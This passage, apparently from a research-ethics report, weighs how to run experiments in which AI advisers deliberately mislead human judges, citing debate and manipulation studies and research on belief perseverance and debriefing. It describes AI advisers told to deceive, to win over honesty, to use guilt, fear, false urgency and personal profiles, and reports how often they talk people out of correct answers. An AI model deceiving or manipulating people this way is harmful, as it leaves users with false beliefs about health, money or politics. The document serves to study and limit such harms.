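| Type of question | Harm a false answer could do | Realism lost |
|---|---|---|
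| Stories the judge cannot read | Almost none | Judges have no beliefs of their own, and the adviser's main advantage is access to the text |
| Obscure science and technology | Usually minor embarrassment | Judges have weak beliefs and little reason to care about the answer |
| Invented products | Little direct harm, but attitudes to similar real products may change | Judges have no experience of the product and cannot look it up |
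| Real claims about health, money or security | Bad decisions about medicine, savings or passwords | Little, apart from the artificial setting |
| Real political questions | Changed votes or donations | Little, but many have no agreed right answer, so researchers can measure persuasion but not error |

### Stories the judge cannot read

Debate researchers often use stories because they can create an expert by letting only one side read the text. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, researchers hired 30 people to judge arguments about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The stories were typically about 7,000 tokens long, or roughly 5,000 words. The researchers used only questions that earlier readers with unlimited time had always answered correctly, so there was little doubt about the right answers.

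Michael and colleagues also used mid-twentieth-century science fiction. They told AI debaters that the questions were hard to answer from a short quotation but easy for someone who understood the whole story. An adviser can therefore mislead the judge by quoting a sentence out of context, which is also a common way to mislead people about real documents. Afterwards, researchers can give judges the story and let them check the answer themselves.

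The adviser's advantage is artificial, however. It comes from a text that the judge can't see, whereas an advanced AI system might also reason better than its supervisor and know more about everything. Carro and colleagues point out that the reading task is not especially complex, and that in earlier research without this kind of private information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Good results with hidden stories may therefore exaggerate how much debate would help elsewhere. Judges also have no reason to prefer one ending to another, so these experiments show little about how an attacker could exploit what people already believe.

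Fiction protects judges less when it resembles their own lives. Shen and colleagues told participants that the conversations were about "a fictional everyday scenario". Someone persuaded that a fictional person should start investing may draw the same conclusion about their own savings. The researchers later revealed the assistant's hidden incentive, asked participants how morally wrong it was, and told them which experimental condition they had been in. A detective story needs less explanation afterwards because few judges will ever face a similar decision.

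### Obscure science

Carro and colleagues wanted questions with a definite answer that ordinary people could guess at but were unlikely to know. They chose ten topics, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and 3D-printed organs, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Before hearing any arguments, human judges chose the true statement 48% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing.

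The researchers analysed 507 human judgments in five versions of the experiment. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. In the basic version of debate, it rose from 41% to 58%. The paper reports that 22.5% of judges with a single adviser switched from the true answer to the false one, compared with 4.35% of judges in debates. These percentages include judges who were wrong from the start. Among judges who started out right, 18 of 41 (44%) switched to the false answer with a single adviser, compared with 4 of 38 (11%) in debates. Some of the 41 had an adviser who defended the true answer, so the rate among those with a wrong adviser was probably higher than 44%.

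Judges with a single adviser also became more confident, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, although they were no more accurate. Greater confidence makes a false belief more harmful, because a confident person is less likely to check it and more likely to repeat it.

The false beliefs could also be broader than the question. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a general position on the topic. For example, a debater disputing that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s had to maintain that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. One argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge convinced by this might leave doubting that Concorde ever flew.

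In another version, judges watched a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy was 58%, about the same as when the question matched the debate. The result was not significantly better than chance, but it is a reason to correct the general falsehood as well as the specific answer.

The study had other ethical safeguards besides ethics approval and consent. An opening page explained the study's purpose and length, how the researchers would protect participants' data, and how to withdraw. Each participant saw only one debate or adviser, and average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour.

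The researchers put some participants in a chat room without telling them whether the others were people or AI systems. The description of the procedure ends with the participant's final answer and confidence rating and mentions no debriefing. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. If they made a mistake, the "honest" adviser would have taught participants something false, and a debriefing would have repeated it.

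The researchers left out more than a quarter of the about 690 people who took part. They removed some for failing an attention check or finishing too quickly. They removed others at random to balance the number of people whose general belief about the topic was right or wrong at the start. The people removed at random may have read misleading arguments without contributing to the results. In the example study, the researchers should ask about beliefs first and stop admitting people to a group once it is full.

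### Invented products

Google DeepMind's experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covered money, health and public policy. In the financial experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they compared two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. The researchers invented all of the funds and supplements. The policy experiments used real policies, such as letting the police use live facial recognition, but the charities campaigning for and against them were fictional.

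The researchers cited the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for American research ethics, to justify their refusal to cause real harm. They also kept the stakes small. American participants in the policy experiments could donate part of a $3 bonus, and those in the financial experiments could invest an extra $1.

Inventing the products reduced the potential harm, but it required other lies. The researchers told people they were testing a new investment or health platform. In the policy experiments, they said they were working with local non-profits, and they stopped participants from leaving the browser window so nobody could look up the charities. They also said they would run participants' investments through a "Historical Market Replay", which never took place. They explained this last deception in the debriefing.

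All of this is deception by the experimenter, which judges in the example study would not face. A designer who follows the no-deception rule could tell judges at the start that the products are fictional and pay them for working out which one better fits a customer's needs. The attacker could still mislead judges about the products, but the researchers couldn't find out whether judges would spend their own money on one, because judges wouldn't buy a supplement they knew was fictional.

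False beliefs about invented products can also affect real decisions. One invented fund held young companies in fields like artificial intelligence and robotics, and might gain or lose 25% or more in a year. If an AI persuades a participant to put most of their imaginary money into it, they may look more favourably on similar real funds. Telling them that the fund does not exist would not correct the impression that risky technology funds are a good idea, so the debriefing should address that impression directly. Researchers should also return any money that participants gave to an invented charity.

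### Real health and political claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues used 121 real claims about COVID-19. Some, such as one about whether the drug hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients, affect people's health decisions. From 650 people, the researchers chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

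Each judge rated a claim true or false, discussed it over three rounds with an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then rated it again. Each session took about 11 minutes. The researchers analysed 448 of these sessions, as well as 448 debates involving 51 of the same people.

The AI systems could cite real web pages, but judges could not read the pages themselves. The researchers deliberately included misinformation that supported the false version of each claim, and sometimes had to search unreliable websites to find it. Their instructions told the adviser that its main objective was winning, "not absolute honesty". The results for single advisers were as follows:

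| Judge's first answer | Answer the adviser defended | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

When the adviser was wrong, judges who had been right switched to the false answer in 71 sessions (50.7%). Judges with mainstream views switched 60.5% of the time and sceptics 39.1%. Perhaps the sceptics also trusted the adviser less, but the experiment did not test this.

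An adviser can also do harm by confirming a mistake. When judges with mainstream views started out wrong and stayed wrong, their confidence rose by 20 points on average after they talked to a single adviser, compared with 10 points after a debate. Judges with mainstream views also went from right to wrong less often in debates (8.6%) than in all single-adviser sessions (22.9%).

Rahman and colleagues report that an ethics board approved the study, and offer to provide the documents on request. They describe each session from the terms and conditions to the judge's written explanation of the verdict, but do not mention debriefing. They may have debriefed people without reporting it, but with claims like these, readers should be able to find out whether anyone told the judges in those 71 sessions that they had been right the first time.

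Other researchers have reported stronger protection for participants. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four studies that deliberately exposed some people to potentially false claims. The consent form warned that information might be inaccurate, and the researchers did not hide that participants were talking to an AI. Everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy had to complete a structured corrective debriefing before leaving.

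Bad practical advice is easier to correct than a belief about a conspiracy, because participants can learn what to do instead. The bad advice in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* concerned everyday security, such as passwords, firewalls and screen locks. Participants might have changed the settings on their own computers that evening, so it was important that the researchers taught them the correct advice in the same session.

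Changes to political opinions are harder to undo. After the Google DeepMind experiments, researchers could tell participants that an AI had tried to manipulate them about facial recognition, but not which opinion was correct. Participants might keep the new opinion, return to the old one, or no longer know which of their reasons were their own.

The best argument for using real claims is that people already have beliefs about them, which an attacker might exploit. But people also have firm beliefs about harmless subjects. Many think Napoleon was unusually short, although he was about average height for his time. Researchers could collect a hundred such misconceptions and test whether an adviser can reinforce them, or talk people who know the truth out of believing it. Using health claims would be justified only if researchers had a specific reason to think people judge them differently.

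### How many correct answers the example study would put at risk

Results from earlier experiments can help an ethics board estimate how many false beliefs a study will cause. Suppose judges in the example study give a first answer before meeting the adviser, and 60% of these answers are right, about the same share as among Rahman and colleagues' judges. In the 600 misleading sessions, 360 judges would start with a correct answer. If 50.7% of them switched to a wrong answer, the study would cause about 183 false beliefs.

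The earlier estimate of 240 wrong verdicts, based on the 40% error rate in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, included judges who had been wrong or had no opinion before the adviser spoke. The 183 judges all had the right answer at first and then abandoned it.

A board will also want to know how many people this affects. If the four sessions were independent, each judge would have about a 48% chance of losing at least one correct answer. About 145 of the 300 judges would then be affected, so the researchers should plan to correct specific false answers for about half of their participants.

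At the same rates, the experiment would also correct about 224 wrong first answers, most of them with an honest adviser's help. Judges would abandon about 37 correct answers even though their advisers defended the right answer, which brings the total lost to 220. The gains and losses nearly cancel out, but someone else learning the truth doesn't help a judge who leaves with a false belief about medicine.

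The figure of 183 is only a planning estimate, based on 140 sessions. If the sessions were all independent, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, which would put the number between about 150 and 210. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the sessions involved the same people.

The people and the questions would also be different. The judges in the example study would lose about 141 correct answers if they all behaved like the sceptics, and about 218 if they all behaved like the judges with mainstream views. People who were less sure of their first answer also switched more often. With a hidden detective story, a correct first answer may be just a lucky guess, so a judge might give it up easily but would lose very little. The adviser in the example study was GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models, and a newer adviser might persuade more people.

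Some judges also change their minds for reasons unrelated to misleading advice. In the COVID-19 experiment, 10.4% of correct judges switched to the wrong answer even though the adviser agreed with them. A judge who clicks "false" at the end of an 11-minute session may also not believe that answer an hour later.

Researchers should therefore run a pilot and update the estimate before recruiting all 300 judges. They would need about 83 sessions with a misleading adviser to observe 50 judges whose first answer was correct. The margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, which is large but enough to tell a switching rate of 20% from one of 50%. If the rate is much higher than expected, they should return to the board before continuing.

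### Limits on the attacker

The designer also has to decide which attacks to permit. The adviser in the example study must be able to lie, but it doesn't need to try everything that might work.

A sensible rule is to let the adviser invent evidence only about fictional people and events. An invented witness in a detective story harms no one. If the question is medical, however, the judge might repeat an invented study to relatives, and attributing the study to a real hospital could damage that hospital's reputation.

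Banning fabrication doesn't stop an adviser from misleading people. One false claim in Rahman and colleagues' set was that blood pressure drugs make COVID-19 more severe. In one of their debates with an AI judge, the debater defending this claim admitted that clinical studies did not support it, but still argued that a theoretical risk "warrants caution". A human judge who took these drugs might have stopped taking them because of this argument. Researchers should exclude claims like this one even if the attacker is allowed to use only genuine sources.

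The Google DeepMind experiments give some idea of how much a ban on deception weakens an attacker. One group talked to the manipulative AI, another talked to the AI told not to deceive, and a third read cards with one-sided information. The table shows how many people changed sides when the AI or the cards opposed their first view.

| | Information cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
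|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Money | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The restricted AI did almost as well as the manipulative version on policy and money, but was clearly weaker on health. The two versions differed in more than honesty, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of lying. Still, researchers who ban deception in a financial experiment may lose little.

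Emotional pressure is harder to justify than a lie about a story, because it can hurt people even if they don't believe what they're told. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* lists eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception. In the policy experiments, at least one of these tactics appeared in 30% of the manipulative version's replies and 9% of the restricted version's.

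Conversations in which the AI appealed to fear or guilt changed people's beliefs less often than other conversations. Attempts to make people distrust other groups or institutions were associated with more belief change. This doesn't prove that fear and guilt are ineffective, since the AI may have used them mostly on people who were already resisting. But these results give no reason to think that researchers must frighten people to find out how easily an AI can mislead them. The example study should ban threats, appeals to guilt, and attacks on the judge's sanity or competence. It could allow mild flattery and a false deadline within the story.

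An attacker with personal data about someone can choose the argument most likely to work on them. Rahman and colleagues tested this only with AI judges. They gave an adviser a profile of its judge, including age, income, religion and beliefs about COVID-19, and told it to use the profile to its advantage. The profiles came from real participants, but the human judges never faced a personalised adviser, so the result is only weak evidence of how vulnerable people are. In a human study, researchers could start with harmless information, such as whether someone prefers short or detailed explanations, and ask for consent to use it to tailor arguments. They should not give the adviser anything about a judge's health, religion, debts or relationships.

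The same argument puts some people at greater risk than others. In the Google DeepMind health experiments, participants chose which of the three health problems to discuss, which made the conversation more relevant to them but meant that some discussed supplements for a condition they had. The researchers left the study of highly personalised attacks on vulnerable people to future work. The example study can avoid this problem by using detective stories, though researchers should still warn judges if a story involves suicide or abuse and let them choose another. If researchers use health questions, they should not assign people questions about their own illnesses or medicines. The results will then leave out the people most likely to be harmed in real life, but a first study does not need them.

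Judges shouldn't have to act on the adviser's advice outside the experiment. Researchers can ask judges which fund they would choose without letting them move real savings, or offer an imaginary purchase with a small bonus at stake. The adviser should not send links, recommend real products or suggest contacting anyone. Researchers can test a design by imagining that a judge follows the adviser's last message exactly and closes the browser before the debriefing. If that could cost the judge more than a few pounds or affect their health, the researchers should change the question or the rules.

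An AI adviser may ignore an instruction to stay within these limits. The researchers can run it on simulated judges first, read the worst conversations, and add a filter that blocks prohibited messages before a judge sees them. Google DeepMind's researchers also used simulated participants for attacks that would have been unacceptable with people. With them, the version told to manipulate used at least one of the eight tactics in 64.5% of its replies, about twice as often as with real participants. Simulated judges can reveal more extreme behaviour without subjecting participants to it, but they can't show whether the tactics would work on a person.

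Finally, the designer has to limit how long the attacker has. Carro and colleagues allowed three turns of up to 100 words, while Google DeepMind's participants exchanged at least five messages with the AI. A minimum length makes conversations easier to compare, but judges must be able to stop early without losing their basic pay. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges completed an average of 6.6 single-adviser sessions, or more than an hour of conversation in which about half the advice was wrong.

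The example study could reduce each judge's exposure to deception by recruiting 1,200 judges to answer one question each, instead of 300 to answer four. It would still have 600 misleading sessions, but no judge would face more than one. If consent, instructions and debriefing take 10 minutes per person at £12 an hour, the extra 900 judges would add about £1,800 to the cost. That is probably worth paying for health questions, but hardly necessary for detective stories.

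## How long a false belief from an experiment can last

The researchers in the example study can tell judges the right answer a minute after a misleading adviser has talked them out of it, but the harm may last longer than a few minutes. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often don't return completely to what they believed before, even after learning that the evidence for their new belief was false. They call this belief perseverance.

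### False scores and invented firefighters

In the classic experiments, reported in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. They presented the task as a test of social sensitivity. They then gave each participant a score unrelated to her answers, and in the debriefing revealed that they had assigned the scores at random.

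*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports that participants understood and accepted the explanation that their scores were false. But those given good scores still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those given bad ones. In the second experiment, other participants watched the scoring and the debriefing, and they also kept false impressions of the person they had watched. Vanity or hurt pride can't fully explain this, because the observers weren't scored themselves.

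Some participants received a longer debriefing, which also explained the psychological process that lets a false impression outlast its evidence. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) reports that the longer debriefing removed more of the effect than withdrawing the score alone.

Anderson and colleagues found the same problem with beliefs about the world. They gave 60 Stanford students two case studies, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one. Half the students read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and half read the opposite. Every student wrote a page explaining the pattern. Two-thirds of them then learned that the researchers had made up the evidence. All the students then estimated what percentage of risky choices good and bad firefighters would make. The table shows the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate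 for bad ones.

| What the case studies suggested | Students not debriefed | Students debriefed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-takers make better firefighters | 51.8 | 36.0 |
| Cautious people make better firefighters | −14.2 | −1.3 |
| Gap between the two groups | 66.0 | 37.3 |

About 57% of the gap remained after the debriefing. Ten other students, who had read no case studies, averaged 25.5, so both debriefed groups' averages were still skewed toward the invented evidence.

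Each group had only 10 or 20 students, and the researchers measured their beliefs in the same session. The researchers had also told the students that they themselves didn't know the true relationship, so the students had nothing to replace the false one with. Researchers in the example study know the right answer and can show judges the passage that proves it, so 57% is probably too pessimistic for a detective story. The result is more relevant as a warning about a debriefing that reveals only that the adviser had orders to mislead, and not which of its claims were false.

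### Why people keep the belief

Anderson and colleagues suspected that the belief lasted partly because students had written an explanation for it. A student might reason that a bold firefighter will enter a burning building sooner. That reason doesn't depend on the case studies, so it still seems good after the student learns that the cases were fictitious. In a second experiment, the researchers asked only some students for an explanation, and the results supported their suspicion.

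Miketta (2018), in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, reviews further evidence. People who wrote their own explanations for an outcome kept believing in it more after it was discredited than people who read someone else's explanations, even especially convincing ones. In another experiment, participants who had to count backwards from 200 in threes before learning that the information was false kept less of the belief, presumably because they had less chance to think of reasons for it.

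Other results fit less well. In one experiment, an immediate correction left as much of the false belief as one that came five minutes later. In another, asking people for many explanations instead of a few could eliminate the effect, perhaps because they struggled to think of enough good ones.

Still, anyone designing a judge experiment should be concerned that explaining a verdict may make a false belief last longer. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges finished each session by explaining their verdict in writing. A judge who writes that the gardener had debts and knew the combination of the safe may still suspect the gardener after learning that the adviser was lying. The designer could ask a random half of the judges for written reasons and check whether their errors last longer than those of the other half.

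Judges may also remember the false claim after forgetting the correction. People recognise a familiar claim almost automatically, but need more effort to recall where they heard it and whether anyone corrected it. A month later, a judge might remember the gardener's debts but not the screen explaining that the adviser had invented them. A correction that repeats the claim could also make it more familiar.

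After a correction, people hold on to false bad scores as well as false good ones, though they should be glad to give up the bad ones. This is hard to explain if, as some psychologists think, people resist corrections because accepting one means admitting that somebody fooled them. In one experiment that Miketta describes, false good scores affected recipients and observers equally after a correction, but false bad scores affected recipients less than observers. Wanting to think well of oneself seems to weaken perseverance but not prevent it.

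### Corrections to part of a story

Ross and colleagues withdrew all the evidence for a belief. A misleading adviser is more likely to mix a few false claims with many true ones, so research on the continued influence of misinformation is more relevant. In a typical experiment, participants read a news report about a made-up event and later learn that one claim about its cause was false. The researchers then ask about the event and count how many answers still rely on that claim. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which readers of a fictional report still believed that arson had caused a fire after reading a correction. Greenspan and Loftus describe a similar effect in courtrooms, where evidence that jurors have been told to ignore still affects their verdicts.

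After a debriefing, a judge might correctly say who stole the necklace but still describe the innocent gardener as having money troubles, a detail the adviser made up. A follow-up limited to the verdict would miss this, so it should also include questions whose answers depend on such details.

### Remembering a claim without believing it

People can also remember something they no longer believe. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) asked 20 people to copy simple actions on camera. Two days later, the participants watched a doctored video that seemed to prove they had performed two other actions, such as saluting. They rated, on an 8-point scale, how strongly they believed they had performed each action and how strongly they remembered doing it. About four hours later, the researchers revealed which clips were fake and asked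 for the ratings again.

| | Belief before debriefing | Belief after | Memory before debriefing | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions people had performed | 7.2 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Actions in the fake clips | 5.9 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Actions nobody had suggested | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

After the debriefing, people believed in the fake actions no more than in actions nobody had suggested, but they still seemed to remember the fake ones better. They had also become slightly less sure of things they really had done.

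Greene and colleagues found a similar pattern with more elaborate false memories. They told 123 people that they had got lost in a shopping centre at the age of five, and encouraged them over two interviews to recall the event. By the end, 17 people said they remembered it and another 64 believed it had happened. Just after the debriefing, one participant explained that the event still seemed real because "it's just the whole scene, it makes sense." Three days after the debriefing, 101 people answered a follow-up survey. Six still remembered the event and eight still believed in it, but only two did both, and those two may really have got lost on another occasion.

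More forceful suggestion may have longer-lasting effects. In another study that Greene and colleagues describe, interviewers used guided imagery and praised participants for producing details of invented childhood events. A year later, after a full debriefing, about a quarter of the participants still accepted or remembered the false event. Some of these events were so ordinary that they may really have happened.

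Remembering that the adviser mentioned the gardener's debts does a judge little harm, as long as the judge knows that the debts were invented. Greene and colleagues cite evidence that people act on what they believe and not on memory alone. Researchers should therefore ask about belief and memory separately, and worry mainly about belief.

### Lasting distrust and bad feelings

A judge can give up every false belief and still leave with a different attitude towards AI. After an AI adviser deceives them, they might ignore good advice from a medical chatbot the following week. Separately, a judge might trust chatbots as much as before but doubt the next researcher's instructions, which is the effect experimental economists fear.

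Some loss of trust in AI could be useful. Greenspan and Loftus cite a study in which people who took part in a misinformation experiment and later learned the truth were less likely to fall for other fake news. But the lower ratings for real actions in the experiment by Clark and colleagues suggest that a correction can also make people doubt things that are true. To tell healthy caution from blanket distrust, researchers have to offer judges good advice as well as bad.

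Unpleasant feelings may last too. In Miketta's own experiments, people who received false negative feedback still showed unwanted effects a day or more after the debriefing. Participants whom other players had apparently excluded from a virtual ball game still felt worse several hours later. Being fooled about a detective story should hurt less, but the follow-up could include a question about whether judges feel foolish or angry.

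### How long the effects of AI conversations last

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, followed people for one to two months, but they used an AI to try to move people towards the truth. They ran one experiment with 472 people after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and another with 1,042 people after the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. All participants held conspiratorial views about the event. Those who talked to an AI that argued against these views lost about 7 points more belief in their own theory, on a 100-point scale, than those who discussed something unrelated with the AI.

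About two months after the first experiment, someone made a second attempt on Trump's life. People who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of the others of believing that the truth about this new attempt would stay hidden from most people. A follow-up about a month after the Kirk experiment showed that the conversation had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a more recent mass shooting, but reduced belief in conspiracy theories in general by about 3 points.

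Participants in both follow-ups answered questions about conspiracy theories other than the ones the AI had discussed. Their answers suggest that some scepticism carried over, but cannot show how much of the original change remained. They are also weak evidence about how long a false belief would last, because someone who has learned the truth may keep meeting evidence for it, while someone with a false belief may see it contradicted or, among like-minded friends, constantly supported.

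Measuring how long a false belief lasts is hard to justify, because researchers have to leave it uncorrected. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, the AI moved some people towards false beliefs, but debriefing was compulsory, so any later follow-up would measure how well the correction had worked, not how long the beliefs would have lasted without it. Shen and colleagues studied both harmful and benign persuasion and found a 16-point change, but they collected the ratings straight after the conversation.

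Greenspan and Loftus could leave some people uncorrected because the falsehoods were trivial and did not involve AI. In their first experiment, 373 students watched a 45-second video of a theft. Leading questions suggested to some of them that a woman's grey jacket was red and that the thief had stolen a camera instead of a wallet. The researchers debriefed some students immediately and left others uncorrected until all the students were questioned again about a week later. Some students gave the false answers even after being debriefed. Being wrong about a stranger's jacket for a week is very unlikely to hurt anyone, but it would be unacceptable to wait that long to correct a false claim about a vaccine.

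### Whether warnings reduce the after-effects

Judges who know about the coin flip should be easier to correct than judges deceived about the adviser, because they can doubt each claim from the start instead of having to revise their beliefs later. Greenspan and Loftus cite research showing that warnings about misinformation generally work better before people encounter it than after. Honest researchers may also be more believable in the debriefing, since someone who has just learned that the researchers lied might suspect that the explanation is another trick.

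On the other hand, a warned judge who still chooses the wrong answer was convinced despite knowing that the argument might be a lie. They may have thought of their own reasons for that answer, and admitting the mistake may be more embarrassing because they were warned. Honesty doesn't prevent every after-effect either. Miketta also showed people very distressing film clips without deceiving them, and participants reported effects three weeks after the debriefing.

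This evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments compared people misled by a disclosed adversary with people deceived by the researchers. The example study could make that comparison if its ethics board allowed authorised deception. Some judges would learn about the coin flip, and others would read that the adviser was a tool already checked for accuracy. A week later, the researchers should compare everyone in the two groups, not only those who chose wrong answers. People who choose wrong answers despite a clear warning may be unusually easy to persuade, so comparing only them with deceived judges could make warnings look less useful than they are.

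### What the example study should measure

Researchers should record each judge's answer and confidence before the adviser speaks, after the verdict and again after the debriefing. The measurement after the debriefing is a poor guide to what judges will believe later, partly because some people say what they think researchers want to hear. In Greene and colleagues' study, 17% of those who answered the follow-up survey said they had definitely or probably gone along with the interviewer. The team sent that survey from a researcher who had not interviewed the participants, and other teams could easily do the same.

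The main follow-ups should come after a week and after a month. A test after one week would refresh judges' memories for the later test, so a random half of the judges should take each. Both tests should cover four possible after-effects:

| What may persist | What to measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Choice of answer, confidence, and answers to questions that depend on the adviser's inventions | Stories the judge discussed with an honest adviser, and stories the judge never discussed |
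| Memory without belief | Whether the judge remembers a claim and, separately, whether they think it is true | Plausible claims that no adviser made |
| Changed trust in AI | How often the judge follows a new assistant when it is right and when it is wrong | People who answered the original questions without an adviser |
| General suspicion | Whether the judge believes the researchers' statements about pay and the new assistant's accuracy | People who answered the original questions without an adviser |

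The stories that judges never discussed are important because they show how often judges are wrong when they guess. With two possible answers, a judge who has forgotten everything will be wrong about half the time. An error rate of 50% after a month might therefore mean that judges have forgotten both the adviser's argument and the correction, not that half of them still believe the adviser. The researchers could write eight stories, give each judge four at random, and ask about all eight in the follow-up.

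Suppose judges are wrong on 50% of the stories they never discussed, 20% of those they discussed with a misleading adviser and 10% of those they discussed with an honest one. They clearly remember something from the debriefing, since they do much better than chance on the stories they discussed. But they learned the right answer to all of those stories, so the extra 10 percentage points of error with a misleading adviser are probably a lasting effect of the misleading arguments. If 80% of judges return, about the same share as in the study by Greene and colleagues, the one-month test will cover about 240 sessions with each kind of adviser. The margin of error for the difference will be about 6 percentage points if we treat sessions as independent.

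Comparing stories works for specific beliefs but not for trust or suspicion, because a judge who has stopped trusting AI may distrust it on every question. To measure changes in trust or suspicion, the researchers need a separate control group. They could recruit 450 people and randomly assign 150 to answer the questions without an adviser. The control group should take the same follow-up tests after the same delay, in case something else, such as a news story about a dishonest chatbot, changes everyone's trust in the meantime.

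To find out how long false beliefs last without a correction, the researchers could delay the right answer to one story for each of the 150 judges in the one-week test. The psychological association's standards can permit such a delay, and the consent form can say that one answer will arrive a week later. If 80% of the judges return, the researchers could compare about 60 uncorrected misleading sessions with 180 corrected ones. With a margin of about 14 points, that is enough to detect a difference between error rates of 40% and 20%, but not a small difference. The researchers should send the missing answer to all 150 judges after the week, including those who skip the test. They should not delay any answers to medical questions.

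## Debriefing that corrects false beliefs

Ethics codes require researchers who mislead people to debrief them, but researchers rarely check whether the debriefing works. Greene and colleagues cite a review of misinformation studies from 2016 to 2021 in which less than 1% of papers reported following up with participants to check. Fewer than a quarter reported rebutting the specific falsehoods that participants had seen. Some researchers told the reviewers that they had done more than their papers reported.

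*Honesty in Human Subject Research* quotes a list of four purposes for a debriefing: to remove false beliefs, relieve distress, justify the deception to the people deceived, and let them withdraw their data. It objects that a debriefing can't undo deception, because nobody can consent to being deceived afterwards. This objection has little force in the example study if judges knew about the coin flip before they agreed to take part, but the researchers still have to correct the false beliefs.

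### What a standard debriefing leaves behind

In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested the kind of debriefing that most university ethics boards accept. They recruited 1,827 people online and repeated two earlier experiments, one with misinformation about COVID-19 and the other with misinformation about elections. Participants who read the misinformation answered questions about their beliefs either before or after reading the debriefing. A comparison group read harmless material instead.

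The COVID-19 misinformation raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points among people who answered before the debriefing. Among those who read the debriefing first, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than in the comparison group. This 5.9-point difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not show that the debriefing reduced hesitancy. The election misinformation had no detectable effect on participants as a whole, but it affected several measures among Republicans, and the debriefing did not correct those effects.

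Standard debriefings worked more consistently in another experiment, in which 1,739 people read non-political myths, such as the claim that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. Clayton and colleagues think this is because few people have strong beliefs about such things beforehand.

The vaccine result gives a rough idea of how many false beliefs could remain after debriefing in the example study, where misleading advisers talk judges out of about 183 correct answers. After the standard debriefing, 8.4/14.3, or 59%, of the effect on vaccine hesitancy remained. If the same share applied here, judges would still believe about 107 of the 183 false answers.

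That number is very uncertain. The two effects have standard errors of 3.6 and 2.9 points, so they are compatible with a ratio anywhere from about 22% to more than 100%. The example study could therefore be left with anywhere from 40 false answers to all 183.

Also, the 59% is an average shift in attitudes to vaccination, while the 183 are individual wrong answers to questions with a definite solution. Someone can accept that an article about vaccines was false and still feel uneasy about being vaccinated, but a judge who has read the passage where the niece hides the necklace has little reason to keep blaming the gardener. The 59% is probably too pessimistic for detective stories. It may be more realistic for medical questions, especially if the debriefing says only that some of the adviser's claims were false.

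### Naming the false claim

The best evidence for a more specific debriefing comes from a second experiment by Greenspan and Loftus, who again used leading questions to suggest that the thief in a video had stolen a camera and that a woman's jacket was red. They then randomly gave each student no debriefing, a typical one or a longer one. In the typical debriefing, students learned that the study had contained misinformation. In the longer one, the researchers also explained how memory errors happen, reassured students that such errors are normal, and told them that the camera detail was false, but deliberately did not mention the jacket.

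Of the 529 students who completed the first session, 448 returned about eight days later, and the researchers analysed the answers of 439. The table shows how many of those who had given a false answer after the leading questions repeated it.

| Debriefing | Still said the thief stole a camera | Still said the jacket was red |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 77% |
| Typical | 65% | 78% |
| Longer, naming the camera | 18% | 74% |

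The students in the last row all read the same explanation of how memory goes wrong, but it helped them only with the claim it named. The 18% comes from fewer than 30 people, so the exact figure could easily differ in another experiment. Still, a fall from 65% to 18% is hard to attribute to chance, and the jacket question shows that the extra explanation can't have caused it.

At these rates, judges in the example study would repeat about 139 of their 183 false answers a week later if they weren't debriefed, 119 after a typical debriefing and 33 after one that named the falsehood. The 119 is close to the 107 from the vaccine experiment partly by coincidence, because one experiment counted repeated answers and the other measured a shift in attitudes. Both experiments suggest that a vague debriefing could leave more than half of the errors in place.

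A specific debriefing doesn't seem to annoy people. Students who read this longer debriefing rated how much they had learned at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.5 after the typical debriefing and 3.0 without one.

Clayton and colleagues also tried to improve on the standard debriefing. They first changed only the timing, debriefing people immediately after measuring the effect of the misinformation, which worked for Democrats but not for participants as a whole. In two further experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, they combined an early debriefing with a detailed fact-check and a button participants had to click to acknowledge that the content was false. This combination improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

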